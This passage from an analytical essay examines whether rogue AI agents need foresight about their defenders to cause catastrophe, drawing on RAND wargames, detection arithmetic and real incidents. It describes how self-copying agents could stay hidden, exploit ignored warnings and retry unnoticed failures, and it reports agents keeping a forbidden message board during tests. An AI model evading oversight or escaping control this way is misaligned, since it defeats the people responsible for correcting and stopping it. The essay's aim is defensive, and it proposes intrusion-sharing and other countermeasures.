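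Suppose each copy has the same small chance of attracting attention each day, and finding one copy leads defenders to all the others. By day 49, the copies have run for a combined total of about 6,400 days. For the agent to have at least even odds of staying hidden until then, the daily chance for each copy must be no more than about 1 in 9,300. A median detection time of ten days corresponds to a daily chance of about 1 in 15, roughly 600 times as high.

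The hidden agent does far better if defenders learn nothing from the copies they find. If they remove only the copies they come across, and half of all copies last longer than ten days, the swarm still grows on average, doubling every ten days instead of every five. About half of such swarms would die out early by chance, because each starts with a single copy. The benefit of hiding therefore depends heavily on how much defenders can learn about the other copies from finding one. This is a strong reason for organisations to share what they learn about an intrusion, even when it did little damage to their own systems.

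### Whether people are too unpredictable

A sceptic can object that people are too unpredictable for any agent to carry out such a plan. Some of the cases support this. The people who wrote WannaCry did not foresee that a researcher would buy a meaningless domain name out of habit. NotPetya destroyed every copy of Maersk's directory except one that a power cut had disconnected. A plan lasting months gives people many chances to do something unexpected. If 200 people come across some trace of an agent, and each has a 1 per cent chance of following it up in a way the agent did not expect, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will.

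An agent can rely on habits that many organisations share, such as ignoring the first few warnings, without predicting what each person will do. Knight's staff did not read 97 emails about the error that was about to ruin them, and OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' forbidden message board twice without stopping the tests for good. An agent that expected inaction would have been right both times. It could also leave itself a margin for error, as a general does when he can't know exactly where the enemy will attack.

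Unpredictability protects people best against a plan that a single leak would ruin, and less well against a swarm that can keep working after losing members. Defenders can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If they rebuild a random 5 per cent of their machines every week, an agent hiding on one machine has about a one in four chance of lasting six months, however well it understands the people who work there.

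### Catastrophe without foresight

Carlsmith doubts that any threshold of capability is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and Baum says his seven characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient. The same doubt applies to the ability to anticipate defenders.

Human users can supply the foresight, as Conficker's creators did for their worm. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also had no goals of its own, and people spent years planning the attack. Someone with a very capable AI that can't think strategically could decide when it should act and when it should hide, and leave the work to the AI. This danger may well come sooner than the danger from an AI that can think strategically for itself, because it requires less of the AI. But one person can direct only so many systems, leaves evidence when giving instructions, and can be arrested.

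A system with a privileged position or great speed can also do damage without foresight, as NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage showed. Those events were expensive but recoverable, whereas a nuclear war would be far worse. In RAND's analysis, Vermeer's team thought that firing all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would most likely leave survivors. Such a war would still be cataclysmic, and a faulty warning system might start one without hiding anything or predicting anyone's behaviour. So if a catastrophe means an enormous number of deaths, it does not require a system that anticipates its defenders.

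Extinction is different, because the survivors would keep responding. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, according to Scientific American, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Vermeer's team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be made even deadlier, but people would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them somehow. To overheat the planet, an AI would have to get a few hundred megatons of powerful greenhouse gases produced without international monitors stopping it. Harm this slow gives people a long time to react, so the AI would have to conceal it for just as long. Vermeer says none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident.

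The RAND report expresses more uncertainty about some of this than the four requirements suggest. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes RAND as saying that it could not determine whether the pathogen scenario was a likely extinction risk, and that it was unclear how an AI would help bring about the overheating.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI which had already taken control could force or trick some people into killing others, and would have billions of years to finish. If this is right, hunting down isolated survivors is much less of an obstacle than RAND supposed. But the objection assumes that people have already lost control. To take control, an AI would normally have to defeat their countermeasures, and it would need foresight to do that.

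People might lose control of AI systems even if no system could anticipate its defenders. Baum describes a gradual takeover, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI systems because the systems work well. Eventually people cannot remove the automation without serious breakdowns and suffering, and then they lose oversight of it as well. No AI has to outwit its defenders, because nobody sees a reason to defend anything until stopping would do too much harm. Knight Capital faced a small version of this problem when its technicians left a failing router running because customers relied on it. But a gradual takeover would take years, giving people many opportunities to keep some systems under human control or to practise working without them. The scenario is a reason to worry about dependence on AI, but it doesn't make a short-lived swarm more dangerous.

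### Foresight without catastrophe

An agent that anticipated its defenders well might still fail. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom expects the gap between a superintelligence and people to be like the gap between people and mice. Davis asks what would happen if it were more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control how mice live.

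Resources are one obstacle. In an online discussion of agents that copy themselves, a writer argued that rogue agents of roughly human ability would be hard to eradicate, even with a concerted effort, because suitable chips are spread around the world and mostly untracked, and because governments have rarely eliminated insurgent groups or hacker networks completely. Another participant answered that a larger group of agents is easier to detect, and that it would be relatively easy to stop them from paying for computing.

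The writer agreed that governments could keep the agents small by cutting them off from most of the chip supply, and added that survival alone would not let an agent take over or do significant damage. The writer also declined to claim that "somewhat dumb" agents causing a massive disaster by copying themselves was a key threat to focus on.

This position seems sensible, since rogue agents could be hard to eradicate and still do little damage. Another participant pointed out that the claim about damage leaves out an AI that is too weak to survive by itself but might still do serious harm with the access its developer had given it. That access would make the agent dangerous even if people could remove it quickly.

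Chance is another obstacle. A ten-step plan in which each step works 90 per cent of the time succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. Improving each step to 95 per cent raises this to 60 per cent, while staying at 90 per cent but retrying each failed step once raises it to 90 per cent. Being able to retry therefore helps the agent more than halving its failure rate, but it can retry only if its failures do not alert anyone. Hugging Face's records contain thousands of failed actions. Its security tools detected some of them, but its staff did not connect them in time. An organisation that investigated failed attempts as seriously as successful ones would remove most of the agent's opportunities to retry.

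Defenders also have AI. The superpowers Bostrom describes are relative to everyone else's abilities, so an agent that stays the same becomes weaker by comparison as its opponents get better tools. Hugging Face used language models to detect and investigate the July attack. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has discussed the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that AI systems working for people could copy whatever strategy a rogue system used. The outcome would then depend mainly on which side had more resources. People and companies own nearly all the world's computers, so on this assumption a rogue agent would usually lose.

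The assumption is optimistic in at least two ways. Destroying something is often easier than protecting it, and copying the attacker's strategy does not restore what the attacker has destroyed. Defenders also work under rules that a rogue agent can ignore. Hugging Face had to change models during its own investigation because safety filters blocked its requests. Still, an agent that would defeat unaided people might lose to people with comparable AI systems, provided those systems were reliable and their owners had not switched them off.

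### What scenario exercises can show

In the Washington exercise based on AI 2027, the players had every AI server in the world unplugged and still judged that they had lost. The rogue AI was by then a superintelligence in hiding, and they largely agreed that it would probably find some way to expand its power, perhaps by manipulating people, by hacking, or by a method none of them would think of.

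That judgement shows what a group of well-informed people believed about superintelligence. It is hardly evidence that a real superintelligence would win, because nobody can check a method that nobody can think of. It is even weaker evidence about agents like those of July 2026, which were neither superintelligent nor good at hiding.

The exercise is better evidence about the human side, because real people made the decisions, including the one to disable AI systems that might have helped them. The same is true of RAND's exercise with a simulated National Security Council. Players can learn from these exercises and prepare better, even if the opponent was unrealistic. But an exercise lasting a few hours may leave out the lawyers, technical faults and domestic politics that would slow a real response, or the fear that might speed it up.

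Exercises are weakest at showing how an AI would behave, because a person usually chooses its moves. Nobody can convincingly play an opponent much cleverer than themselves. A weak agent is hard to play for the opposite reason, because a human player will give it strategic sense that it may lack. The Hugging Face attackers mistook their own eviction for a busy server, which few human players would have done in their place.

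Written scenarios have the same problem. In two well-known stories about escaped AIs, a powerful system escapes unnoticed and defeats humanity. In another, several weaker systems leak onto the internet first, governments take control of computing and telecommunications, and rogue AIs play only a small part after that. The writers decided in advance how capable the first escaped system would be and whether people would see it coming, and the endings largely follow from those choices. The stories can reveal a danger that planners have overlooked, but whether they agree is little evidence of how likely that danger is.

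Organisers could reduce this difficulty by letting a current AI model choose the rogue agent's moves, without hints from people about the defenders' plans. A referee would still have to decide which moves succeed. But the players could see whether the model kept falling into obvious traps or avoided them, which would teach them something about its foresight that they couldn't learn from a human stand-in.
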